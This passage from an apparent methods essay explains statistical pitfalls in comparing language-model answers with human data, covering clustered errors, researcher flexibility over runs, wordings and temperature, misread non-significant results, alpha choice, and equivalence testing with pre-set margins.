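*Clustered standard errors* keep all the individual answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this technique from the social sciences into the evaluation of language models. To calculate one, a researcher subtracts the overall average from each answer and adds up the differences within each cluster, then squares each cluster's total, adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of answers. The differences mostly cancel out if answers within a cluster are unrelated, but if those answers tend to fall on the same side of the average, the totals are large and so is the standard error.

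Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for real test results. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in many languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, they were nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.46.

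A *multilevel model* separately estimates the variance between and within clusters, as in the derivation above. It is most useful when the wordings have different numbers of runs, or when the answers cluster in more than one way, such as by session and by question. A *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole wordings instead of single runs, and Lin recommends it as a check on the other methods.

### When there are few clusters

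All of these methods need a reasonable number of clusters. With only a few wordings, the estimated spread between them is unreliable, and the basic clustered formula tends to make it too small. If a researcher uses this formula and the usual cutoff of 1.96 to test a model's average against a fixed number, such as half the pot, the test would reject a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time with 10 wordings and about 15% with five. Analysing the 10 wording averages with an ordinary t-test avoids this, because the t-distribution with 9 degrees of freedom has a higher cutoff, 2.26.

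Lin warns that clustered standard errors can be unreliable with roughly 20 clusters or fewer, depending on the data, and says that multilevel models also need around 20 for stable variance estimates. Corrected versions exist for smaller numbers of clusters. With fewer than five, Lin considers every clustered method highly unreliable and advises researchers to treat the results as essentially descriptive.

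Finding more models is harder than writing more wordings. Didenko and colleagues cite a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters, and panels that treat each model as a cluster have only 11 to 20. They say that with so few clusters, tests with a nominal alpha of 5% reject a true null hypothesis in 8% to 12% of cases. The models are also not a random sample, and some are nearly copies of others. In the GYROval panel, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers in all 214 scenarios where both had usable responses, so the 20 names covered at most 19 distinct models.

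By this standard, results from the four models that Wang and colleagues tested can't support a general claim about language models, no matter how many times each model is run. The tests described earlier can still support separate claims about each model.

### How an analyst can influence the result

Researchers usually run a human study only once because it is expensive. Model runs are cheap, so a researcher can try many set-ups and report the one with the most convenient result, perhaps without noticing that this is a problem.

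The number of runs alone can determine whether a difference is significant. Suppose the gap in the original example were 5 points. With 100 runs, t is 5 / √5 ≈ 2.24 and the difference is significant. With 25 runs, the model's standard error doubles to 2, t falls to 5 / √8 ≈ 1.77, and the difference is not significant. A researcher could therefore favor a finding of no difference by collecting fewer runs, or favor a finding of a difference by collecting more, though extra runs help little once the human standard error is much larger than the model's.

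Choosing the wording gives a researcher even more freedom. In the version with 10 wordings, the highest average would typically be about 44 points and the lowest about 22. A researcher who reported only one wording could make the model look much more generous than people or much less generous, and some wording in between would probably give an average close to 30.

Temperature can also change the average. Suppose a model gives 20 points in 60% of runs and 50 points in the other 40%, for an average of 32. At temperature 0 it would give 20 nearly every time, so its gap from a human average of 30 would change from +2 points to −10. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature. Answers can still differ between runs at temperature 0.

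Temperature doesn't always have a large effect. Didenko and colleagues found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the developers' recommended temperatures for any of eleven models. But nobody can know in advance how large the effect will be in a new scenario. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting how the result changes with temperature, model and scoring method, because averaging more runs under one choice doesn't remove the effect of that choice.

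In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much such choices can change the results. He simulated 85 people's answers to two questionnaires, using 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, personal details and presentation. The people's scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26, while the correlation for simulated participants ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One combination came close, at 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18.

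Some of this spread is noise, because 85 people are a small sample. Cummins repeatedly split the human participants into two halves and found that the halves differed from each other about as much as the models differed from them. On average, 45% of the set-ups came closer to one half of the human data than the other half did, and in 99.7% of the splits at least one set-up did. A researcher free to choose among the 252 set-ups could therefore almost always report that a model matched people better than other people did.

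When the researcher stops collecting runs matters for a similar reason. Suppose a researcher tests a model's average against half the pot after every 10 runs, up to 100, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Even if the model's true average is exactly half the pot, this procedure will produce a "significant" difference about one time in five. A researcher hoping for a match can instead stop while the p-value is still high.

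### What to fix in advance

The best protection is to write the plan down, preferably in a public registry, before collecting the answers. Drawing on Lin's recommendations, a plan for comparing averages should specify:

- the exact model version, the temperature and other settings, and the dates of collection
- the wordings, or the rule for choosing them, and the number of runs of each
- the unit of analysis, the test and the treatment of clustering
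- the rule for stopping
- what happens to refusals and unreadable answers.

Prompts usually need some trial and error, so Lin suggests first registering the plan for developing and checking them, and then registering the final protocol before the main data collection. The report should still disclose the wordings the researcher tried and abandoned.

Lin recommends collecting runs until the estimate reaches a target precision, such as a 95% interval for the model's average no wider than ±0.2 on a five-point scale. This rule doesn't favour either verdict because it ignores the size of the gap between the model and human averages. In the original example, reaching ±2 points would take about 100 runs. If the claim is about wordings in general, the interval also has to account for differences between wordings. With only 10 wordings and a correlation of 0.5, it would never get narrower than about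 ±5 points, no matter how many runs the researcher added. Reaching ±2 would take about 55 wordings with 10 runs each.

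## What a non-significant difference shows, and the choice of threshold

In the invented dictator game, with 100 independent runs of a single wording, the p-value is 0.18, which is too high to conclude that the model gives more than people do. The result also doesn't show that the model gives the same as people do, though many researchers would report this, because the test would often produce a similar p-value even if the model were clearly more generous.

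How often a real gap goes undetected depends on its size. If the true gap were 2 points, a study of this size would find no significant difference 86% of the time, not much less than the 95% for a perfect match. If it were 5 points, this would happen about 40% of the time. The test reaches 80% power, a common target when researchers plan studies, only when the true gap is at least about 6.3 points.

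The verdict also omits information contained in the observed gap. Suppose the true gap is either 0 or 5 points. The observed gap of 3 is closer to 5, and it is about 1.65 times as probable if the true gap is 5 as if it is 0. The data therefore slightly favour a 5-point gap over a perfect match, even though the usual summary would be that the study found no difference.

### Absence of evidence

The same problem arises in medical research. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to calling a clinical trial "negative" when its result is not significant. Usually such a trial has only failed to find evidence of a difference, which is much weaker than showing that there is none.

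One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. It included only 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If the treatments differed by the amount considered clinically worthwhile, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result. A test with an alpha of 0.05 gives a significant result equally often when there is no difference, so the trial was practically useless for telling whether a worthwhile difference existed. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

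Repeating small studies doesn't solve the problem if researchers only count how many results were significant. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five were significant, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in mortality, and the many non-significant results delayed recognition of the main drug's value. The same could easily happen with models. If a model's true gap from the human average was 5 points, and three laboratories each compared it with 36 people, all three would find no significant difference nearly half the time.

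Altman and Bland advise readers to look for an estimate of the size of the association, not only a p-value. A study with a gap of 0.3 points and a standard error of 0.22 would have the same p-value (0.18) as the invented example. But its 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.7 points instead of −1.4 to 7.4, so it would rule out any gap that most researchers would care about. Some non-significant results are therefore good evidence of a near match, but the p-value doesn't show which ones.

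### Power calculated after the result

Some researchers interpret a non-significant result by calculating the power of the test afterwards. They argue that if the power was high and the test still did not reject the null hypothesis, the null hypothesis is probably true or nearly true. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) explain in *The Abuse of Power* why this approach fails, and list 19 journals with articles that recommend some version of it.

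The simplest version is *observed power*, which some statistical programs print automatically. It is the power the test would have if the true gap equaled the observed gap. For the observed gap of 3 points, it is about 27%. Observed power adds no information because it depends only on the p-value and alpha, apart from small effects of the degrees of freedom. A p-value of 0.18 gives an observed power of about 27% in any such study, and a p-value of 0.05 gives about 50%. An ordinary t-test therefore can't produce a non-significant result with high observed power.

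Observed power also ranks non-significant results in the wrong order. It would be about 6% if the observed gap had been 0.5 points and about 48% if the gap had been 4.3 points, though neither gap is significant. If higher power meant stronger support for a match, the study in which the model gave 4.3 points more than people would support a match better than the one with a 0.5-point gap. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

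A more appealing version calculates power for a gap that would matter, whatever gap the study observed. Even when that power is high, a non-significant result doesn't necessarily rule out a gap that large. In the example, the power for a true gap of 8 points is nearly 95%. Yet an observed gap of 4.3 points would be non-significant, and its 95% interval, from −0.1 to 8.7, would include 8. The power calculation can't show this because it doesn't use the observed gap.

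Requiring both high power and a non-significant result also penalises better data. The largest observed gap that is non-significant falls from 4.4 points with 144 people to 2.8 points with 576, so the observed gap of 3 would no longer count as a match. Yet the larger study's interval, 0.2 to 5.8 points, would be stronger evidence against a gap of 8.

Not everyone rejects calculations of this kind altogether. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that the observed power of a single test is often uninformative, but objects to citing Hoenig and Heisey against every use of observed effect sizes in power calculations. A later post, *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), questions why researchers treat power analysis as always desirable before a study but suspect after it. I think both points are fair, but neither helps someone who wants to claim a match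 from one non-significant result. The figures of 60% and 80% power in the example are useful for showing which gaps a study of this design would probably detect, but once the data are in, the confidence interval is more informative.

### Who should get the kidney?

The recent kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues concludes that models judge a patient's responsibility much as people do but, unlike people, do not use that judgment to decide who gets treated. The first half of this conclusion claims a match and depends on non-significant results, while the second claims a difference.

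The study tested 12 models from five developers. Seven of them ran both with and without extended reasoning before the answer, for a total of 19 configurations. In the first experiment, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them drinks heavily, takes drugs, smokes or eats badly. That patient either stops or continues after the diagnosis, so the four habits give eight versions. The kidney goes to the other patient, and the model rates from 1 to 5 how responsible the patient with the habit is for the behaviour, for the disease and for not getting the kidney.

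Each configuration completed 10 sessions. A session stood for one participant and covered all eight versions in one conversation, so its answers were not separate runs in the sense used so far. The human data come from *Should Responsibility Affect Who Gets a Kidney?* (2024), for which Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues recruited 188 people online and gave them the eight versions. Hosseini and colleagues compared the model and human ratings using Welch's test. The table shows the average ratings, with p-values from these tests in brackets.

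| Responsible for | People | All models | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | 4.42 | 4.43 (0.809) | 4.41 (0.671) | 4.45 (0.490) |
| The disease | 3.94 | 3.76 (below 0.001) | 3.91 (0.424) | 3.66 (below 0.001) |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.37 (below 0.001) | 3.55 (0.831) | 3.23 (below 0.001) |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the result for behaviour as near-complete agreement. On the other two questions, they call the reasoning models "statistically indistinguishable" from people. Taken literally, this means only that Welch's test did not reject equal averages. To claim a match, they would need a confidence interval for each gap and a margin to compare it with, and they report neither. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) is stricter about experimental effects, testing them against a margin fixed in advance.

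The published figures allow a rough interval for the behaviour question. The human standard error would be about 0.02 points if each person's eight ratings were unrelated, and about 0.06 if they were perfectly correlated. Human sampling error alone therefore puts a margin of between ±0.05 and ±0.13 points around the gap of 0.01. The models' sampling error probably adds little, since a typical configuration gave its most common rating to this question 84% of the time. So for the average of these 19 configurations, a match within 0.2 points looks well supported, even though the p-value of 0.809 couldn't establish it.

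A claim about reasoning models in general needs a wider interval. Hosseini and colleagues say their claims are about configurations, not single answers, and only eight configurations used reasoning. Suppose the average ratings of those eight on the third question had an SD of 0.3 points, an invented figure. The 95% interval around the gap of −0.01 would then extend between 0.25 and 0.3 points in each direction. Models without reasoning fell 0.33 points below people, which the study treats as a real divergence, and the interval would include gaps almost that large.

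The match on behaviour also depends on the format. When the models got each question in a separate prompt, with no earlier questions or versions, their average rating for behaviour fell by 0.39 points, from 4.43 to about 4.0. People answered the questions in a series, so 4.43 is the right number to compare with theirs, and nobody knows whether their ratings would also fall if they saw each question separately. Still, the change is twice as large as the significant gaps for all models on the other two questions.

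Of the 130 tests of format that Hosseini and colleagues ran, 72% were significant. They rightly point out that this largely reflects high power, not necessarily large effects. Similarly, their non-significant results may reflect low power, not necessarily small effects, because a test across all the models can easily miss a big change in a few of them. For instance, the models chose the patient without the habit in 12% of lung cancer cases, 16% of kidney cases and 23% of hip replacement cases, and a test across models found no significant difference (p = 0.83). But Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning went from 0% in the lung and kidney cases to 85% in the hip cases.

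The human study has a similar problem. When the patient stopped the harmful behaviour, people's average rating of responsibility for the disease fell by 0.33 points. Chan and colleagues sorted each participant's average into "responsible", "neutral" or "not responsible" and compared the proportions, which gave a p-value of 0.07. They concluded that stopping did not affect judgments about the disease. Hosseini and colleagues found a drop of 0.46 points for the models (p < 0.001). Someone who looked only at whether each result was significant would conclude that models respond to this information and people don't, although the drops are similar. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing the sizes of the drops.

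The evidence for their claim of a difference is much stronger. In a second experiment, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, while the models chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of trials. Models also agreed more strongly that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of the behaviour, averaging 5.61 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.90 for people. But the second experiment complicates the claim that models and people agree about responsibility. Models rated responsibility for the behaviour at 5.38 out of 7 and people rated it at 5.95 (p < 0.001). The models' rating was 6.38 when the patient knew the risks and 3.87 when the patient had no easy way to find out, whereas people's ratings hardly changed.

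### When a stricter threshold makes success easier

The nine p-values in the table are all either below 0.001 or above 0.4, so any common threshold would lead to the same verdicts. The choice of threshold often matters more than it does here. A lower threshold (alpha) makes it harder to show a difference, so it makes a match easier to claim when researchers treat a non-significant result as a match.

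The invented example shows how much easier this is. The last three columns give the probability that the study finds no significant difference for each of three possible true gaps.

| Alpha | Largest gap that passes | True gap 0 | True gap 5 | True gap 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.7 points | 90% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 4.4 points | 95% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 5.8 points | 99% | 64% | 17% |
| 0.005 | 6.3 points | 99.5% | 72% | 23% |

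Lowering alpha from 0.05 to 0.005 mainly helps models that don't match human averages. A model that truly gives 5 points more than people would pass in 72% of studies instead of 40%, and one that gives 8 points more would pass over four times as often. A perfectly matching model gains very little, because it would already pass 95% of the time at 0.05.

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, compared the answers of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, with those of people from various demographic groups on 498 contentious survey questions. The null hypothesis was that the two distributions of answers were equal. For every group, the test rejected it on at least 75% of the questions at an alpha of 0.05, and the rejection rates stayed high at 0.01. They note that the lower alpha makes the test less likely to reject.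 Since they were arguing that the model differs from people, the stricter threshold made their claim harder to support, and the high rejection rates at 0.01 make their conclusion more convincing. If they had been arguing for a match, lowering alpha would have made their case look better without any new evidence.

Corrections for multiple tests have the same side effect, because they make the threshold stricter for at least some tests. A researcher who treats non-significant results as matches can therefore find more matches just by correcting for more tests.

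### Should alpha be 0.005?

The conventional 0.05 threshold is controversial. Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, proposed lowering the default to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. Results with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 would be called "suggestive".

Their first argument is that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence. They measure evidence with the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are under the alternative hypothesis than under the null. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2.5 to 3.4, and a p-value of 0.005 corresponds to about 14 to 26. They also estimate that psychology experiments may test only one real effect for every ten true null hypotheses. If so, the odds after a result with a p-value of 0.05 are still about three to one that there is no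 effect.

The second argument concerns the share of significant results that are false. Let φ be the share of tested null hypotheses that are true. Then:

false share = αφ / (αφ + power × (1 − φ))

With one real effect for every ten true null hypotheses, φ is 10/11. Even if every test had 100% power, a third of the significant results would be false at an alpha of 0.05, compared with about 5% at 0.005. With 60% power, as in the invented example, the false share at 0.05 rises to 45%. Benjamin and colleagues also cite replication projects. In psychology, 50% of the original findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85% and 44%.

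Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, agree that a universal threshold of 0.05 is undesirable but don't want to replace it with another one. They argue that nobody has good enough data to estimate what proportion of tested hypotheses are true, and that the answer depends on which hypotheses one counts. They also suspect that results with p-values just below 0.05 replicate badly partly because some researchers adjust their analyses until they get below the threshold. If so, the poor replication would not show that 0.05 itself is the problem.

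Both groups also calculate that keeping the power at 80% with a lower threshold would take samples about 70% larger. In the invented example, that means about 245 people and 170 runs to detect a gap of 6.3 points. Lakens and colleagues worry that researchers would then run fewer replications and rely even more on participants who are easy to recruit. They recommend that researchers weigh the drawbacks and benefits to choose alpha before collecting data, and explain their choice. The best value could be above or below 0.05.

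The case for a threshold of 0.005 seems weaker to me for comparisons between models and people than for psychology in general. It depends heavily on most null hypotheses being true, and there is little reason to expect a model's true average to equal the human one exactly. In the five economic decisions described earlier, 13 of the 20 differences were significant. If half of the null hypotheses were true instead of ten in eleven, only about 8% of significant results would be false at an alpha of 0.05 and a power of 60%. A threshold of 0.005 could still make sense for a surprising claim that a model differs from people, especially if the researcher tried many prompts. But it doesn't support a claim that the model matches people. Benjamin and colleagues themselves write that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not mean accepting it.

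The approach of Lakens and colleagues is more useful here, because how much each error matters depends on what the researcher wants to do with the model. A researcher who wrongly finds a difference may pay for human participants they didn't need, while one who misses a real difference may replace people in many later studies with a model that misrepresents them.

Suppose the true gap is either 0 or 5 points, with equal probability, and the two errors are equally bad. In the example, an alpha of about 0.15 then minimizes the expected loss. If missing the difference is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best alpha is about 0.42, and the largest gap that passes falls to 1.8 points. The observed 3-point gap would pass at 0.15 but not at 0.42.

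An alpha of 0.42 would look absurd in a journal, and a model that matched people perfectly would fail the test 42% of the time. Passing wouldn't establish a match, because a small enough study can miss a large gap at any alpha. Changing the null hypothesis, as an equivalence test such as TOST does, is better than continuing to raise alpha. With that null hypothesis, a stricter alpha makes a match harder to claim.

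## Equivalence testing with a stated margin

The default assumption in an equivalence test is a mismatch, so a small or noisy study makes a match harder to claim. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the margin, which researchers have to do in advance.

### From generic drugs to psychology

The standard equivalence test, TOST, comes from drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that it delivers, on average, about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. Regulators don't expect the two averages to be identical, so they set limits on the difference. In the 1980s, they commonly required the generic's average to be within 20% of the original's.

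When Schuirmann published *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), many analysts used an ordinary test of difference to check whether two drugs were equivalent. They declared the drugs equivalent if the difference was non-significant and the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the equivalence limit. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains in the paper why this method doesn't work.

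Requiring high power and a non-significant result to conclude equivalence penalises precise studies. With an equivalence limit of 20 units and an observed difference of 10, two drugs count as equivalent under this power approach if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2. Under TOST, they count as equivalent only if the standard error is 2, which makes more sense.

The power approach also wrongly declares equivalence more often than its users expected. When the true difference is exactly at the limit, it does so in up to 6% of studies with 10 degrees of freedom and up to 12% with 100, and this maximum approaches 20% as the degrees of freedom increase. With TOST, the rate never exceeds the chosen alpha.

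Schuirmann also objected to Hauck and Anderson's equivalence test, even though it has more power than TOST. Their test subtracts the p-value for one limit from the p-value for the other. A study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 can't rule out a difference beyond either limit, but it would get a combined p-value of 0.04 and pass. TOST uses the larger p-value, 0.44.

According to Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, statisticians proposed testing against the smallest difference of practical interest as early as 1954, but the approach became popular in the social sciences only during the replication crisis. Researchers who repeated well-known studies and found no effect needed a way to show that their results were informative. Lakens blamed the earlier neglect partly on a lack of easy software and of advice on choosing a margin, and published a spreadsheet and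 an R package in 2017. The tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, by Lakens, Scheel and Isager, followed a year later.

### The two tests

Take the invented dictator game again, with a gap of 3 points, a standard error of 2.24 and a margin of 5 points. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least 5 points in one direction or the other. TOST splits it into two hypotheses and tests each separately:

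- Upper test: the true gap is 5 points or more, so the model gives too much.
- Lower test: the true gap is −5 points or less, so the model gives too little.

Each test is an ordinary Welch's t-test, except that it compares the observed gap with the margin instead of with zero:

t (upper) = (3 − 5) / 2.24 = −0.89

t (lower) = (3 − (−5)) / 2.24 = 3.58

With 205 degrees of freedom and an alpha of 0.05, the upper test rejects its hypothesis if t is below −1.65, and the lower test if t is above 1.65. The lower test rejects its hypothesis (p = 0.0002) but the upper test does not (p = 0.19), so the researcher can't claim a match. The upper test's p-value is close to the 0.18 from the test of difference only by coincidence.

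The data do show that the model doesn't give 5 or more points less than people, on average. A researcher who cared only about that could run the lower test alone, called a *non-inferiority test*, and it would succeed here. But a researcher who chooses the direction after seeing the data can choose whichever test succeeds.

A researcher can claim equivalence only if both tests reject, so papers usually report only the larger p-value. For the same reason, TOST needs no correction for running two tests. The true gap can't be both above 5 and below −5, so at most one rejection can be false, and the test for that side falsely rejects at most 5% of the time.

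A confidence interval gives the same result. The upper test rejects when the gap plus 1.65 standard errors is below 5, and the lower test rejects when the gap minus 1.65 standard errors is above −5. Both reject exactly when the interval from gap − 1.65 SE to gap + 1.65 SE lies entirely within the margin. This is a 90% interval because it leaves out 5% on each side. In the example, the interval is 3 ± 3.7, or −0.7 to 6.7, which extends past 5.

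### The possible outcomes

As the example shows, establishing a match requires a small enough standard error as well as an observed gap smaller than the margin. With ten times as much data (1,440 people and 1,000 runs), the standard error would fall to 0.71. The table shows the conclusions from the two kinds of test for several results, always with a margin of 5 points.

| Gap | SE | 95% interval | 90% interval | Difference shown? | Equivalence shown? |
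|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.24 | −1.4 to 7.4 | −0.7 to 6.7 | no | no |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.6 to 4.4 | 1.8 to 4.2 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.9 to 1.9 | −0.7 to 1.7 | no | yes |
| 8 | 2.24 | 3.6 to 12.4 | 4.3 to 11.7 | yes | no |
| 8 | 0.71 | 6.6 to 9.4 | 6.8 to 9.2 | yes | no |

The original result, in the top row, is undetermined. The second row has the same gap but comes from a larger study, which shows that the model is more generous than people, by less than 5 points. "The model differs significantly from people" and "the model matches people within 5 points" would both be correct, and a paper that reported only one would mislead readers.

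When most people hear that a model matches people, they imagine a gap of 0.5 points with the smaller standard error. The interval rules out any gap above about 2 points, although no finite study can show that the gap is exactly zero.

Each test gives the same result for both rows with a gap of 8 points, but the two rows support different conclusions. In the smaller study, the true gap could still be 4.5 points, which would count as a match. In the larger one, the whole interval lies beyond the margin, so the researcher can claim that the model does not match. Testing whether the gap is larger than the margin is called a *minimum-effect test*, and it is the reverse of an equivalence test. The result is worth reporting because showing that the model does not match is a much stronger finding than failing to show that it does.

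### How often a good model passes

The observed gap in the original study would have to be within about 1.3 points of zero to pass, since the interval extends 3.7 points to each side. For a model with a true gap of zero, the power is approximately:

power = 2Φ(margin / SE − 1.65) − 1

Φ is the probability that a value from the standard bell curve falls below the given number. With a margin of 5 and a standard error of 2.24, the power is only about 45%, so a model whose true average matched the human average exactly would fail more often than it passed. If a study had several such scenarios, it would rarely pass in all of them.

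The next table compares TOST with the mistaken practice of treating a non-significant difference as a match.

| True gap | Difference non-significant | TOST shows equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 45% |
| 2 | 86% | 31% |
| 5 | 40% | 5% |
| 8 | 5% | under 1% |

TOST fails good models much more often, but it rarely passes a bad one. At an alpha of 0.01, the interval would extend 5.2 points on each side of the observed gap, so even a gap of zero would fail with a margin of 5.

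To reach 80% power when the true gap is zero, the study would need about 250 people and 170 runs, and more if the researcher expects a small real gap. Halving the margin quadruples the data needed. For two groups of equal size and spread, Lakens calculates that 80% power takes 70 observations per group for a margin of half a standard deviation, 429 for a fifth, and 1,713 for a tenth.

### Choosing the margin

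Schuirmann wrote that the margin should be set by experts in medicine and drug science, "not by the statistician!" Researchers who compare models with people have no regulator to set it for them. They can base it on practical consequences, on how much human studies differ from one another, or on a fraction of the standard deviation. All three approaches can be reasonable but are easy to abuse.

#### Practical consequences

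In pain research, for example, patients with lower back pain mark their pain on a line 100 mm long. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, the smallest difference that matters is 9 mm, because that is where patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". Two treatments whose averages differ by much less than that are interchangeable for most purposes.

The margin depends on how the researcher will use the model's answers. Suppose a charity wants to forecast gifts from 1,000 people who each receive 100 points. An error of 5 points per person adds up to 5,000 points. If the charity could tolerate a total error of 5,000 points but not 10,000, a margin of 5 points per person is justified but 10 is too wide.

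Researchers usually misuse a margin by justifying it for an undemanding use and then relying on the match for a demanding one. A margin of 5 points may suit a rough forecast, but it is too wide to justify replacing a human control group with the model's average in a study of an appeal that raises gifts by 3 points, because the error could be larger than the effect. Borrowing a margin from another field is no better. The 9 mm threshold describes how patients experience pain, so it has no bearing on a dictator game, even if the game also has a 100-point scale.

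#### Differences between human studies

Human averages also vary between laboratories. If the average gift typically differs by 4 points from one study to the next, it seems unfair to require a model to come closer than that. A model that passed the test with a 4-point margin would be about as close to the human average as another group of people would be.

However, some of the variation between studies is sampling error. With an SD of 24, the means of two samples of 144 people from the same population differ by 2.3 points on average, and the means of two samples of 36 differ by 4.5. A researcher who takes the margin from small human studies therefore gets a wide margin because those studies were imprecise. The margin should reflect only the differences that remain after subtracting sampling error. A researcher can also widen the margin by including very different populations, such as students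 in one country and farmers in another.

Even a well-estimated margin of this kind has a weakness, because errors from using different groups of people partly cancel out over many studies, while a model that gives 4 points too much will probably do so every time.

Lakens describes a related method for replications that sets the margin at the effect size the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. The aim is to show that any real effect is too small for the original study to have detected reliably. One study found that exposure to organic food made people's moral judgments harsher. In a replication with 184 people, the two groups' judgments averaged 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale, and TOST rejected differences of 0.384 points or more (p = 0.004).

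This works for its purpose, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that a model matches people, because a smaller original study would give a wider margin and make a match easier to show. With an SD of 24, the margin would be 4.3 points if the original study had compared two groups of 144 people, and nearly 9 points if it had compared two groups of 36.

#### Fractions of a standard deviation

When researchers have no better basis for choosing a margin, they often use a fraction of the standard deviation. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* compared norms in 43 countries before and during the pandemic and used a margin of 0.1 SD, having found no substantive reason for any particular margin. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* used 0.6 SD for response times and concluded that its four test versions could count as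 parallel.

With the human SD of 24, these margins would be 2.4 and 14.4 points in the dictator game. Under the 14.4-point margin, a model that gave 44 points could count as matching people who gave 30. The invented study, which is undetermined with a 5-point margin, would pass at 0.3 SD (7.2 points) and fail at 0.2 SD (4.8 points). Both fractions sound small, so few readers would notice if the researcher had chosen the one that gave the result they wanted.

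A margin set as a fraction of an SD is also ambiguous when people and the model have different spreads. Half an SD is 12 points if the researcher uses the human SD, 5 if they use the model's, and about 10 if they pool all 244 answers. The pooled margin also depends on the number of runs, because more of the model's similar answers lower the pooled SD. Lakens notes that the same standardised margin can mean different raw margins in different studies, and recommends raw units if that is a problem. For points, money or percentages, raw units are almost always clearer.

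For researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests a last resort, which is to use the smallest margin they can test with enough power given the sample they can collect. With 100 people in each of two groups, this is 0.41 SD for 80% power. This margin is a sensible description of what a study can test but a poor definition of a match, because a smaller sample makes it wider. The human sample also limits how narrow a margin any study can test.

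Practical consequences seem the best starting point for setting the margin in most comparisons between models and people, since the reason for wanting a match usually determines how close it needs to be. Differences between human studies can help check whether that margin is realistic.

### Margins chosen after the results

Any result counts as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. In the example, a researcher could claim, after seeing the interval from −0.7 to 6.7, that the model matches people within 7 points. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, consider a researcher who always sets the margin just beyond the far end of the 90% interval. This researcher claims equivalence in every study, so the 5% limit on false claims no longer holds. In their simulations, false claims became more common as the margin depended more closely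 on the data.

Narrowing a margin afterwards is less of a problem. Campbell and Gustafson quote a European drug committee's advice about generic drugs, for which the ratio of the two averages conventionally has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. The committee allows a company to claim a narrower range if the interval is 0.90 to 1.15, but not to widen the limits to fit an interval of 0.75 to 1.20.

A claim of equivalence within the narrowest margin that passes may not replicate. In the larger version of the dictator game, with a gap of 3 and a standard error of 0.71, a researcher could report equivalence within 4.2 points. If the true gap is 3, a second study of the same size would support that claim only about half the time. Researchers can still report the interval, but they shouldn't make a new, narrower margin their main claim.

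A margin fixed in advance can still be badly chosen. Two large trials compared the blood thinner ximelagatran with warfarin, an older drug, and met their planned margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and other clots. An FDA advisory committee later judged the margin too wide. The FDA refused approval, partly because of the margin and partly because of possible liver damage.

The maker of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, planned to show that it worked better than an older treatment and set no margin for showing that it was about as good. The trial failed to show that Afrezza was better, but the FDA accepted that it was not meaningfully worse, because the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference was 0.3 on the usual measure of long-term blood sugar and the standard margin for insulins was 0.4. The reviewers could choose this margin after the trial because it came from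 an existing standard and not from the data.

Comparisons between models and people have no standard margin yet, so a date-stamped registration is the best evidence that the researcher didn't choose the margin to suit the result. Papers should also report the confidence interval, which lets readers who consider 5 points too generous apply their own margin.

### Equivalence tests on language models

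Few studies have applied equivalence tests to language models, and the clearest examples concern annotation, where several people label the same items. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could replace one person without changing how much the group agrees. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to the significance threshold alpha and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

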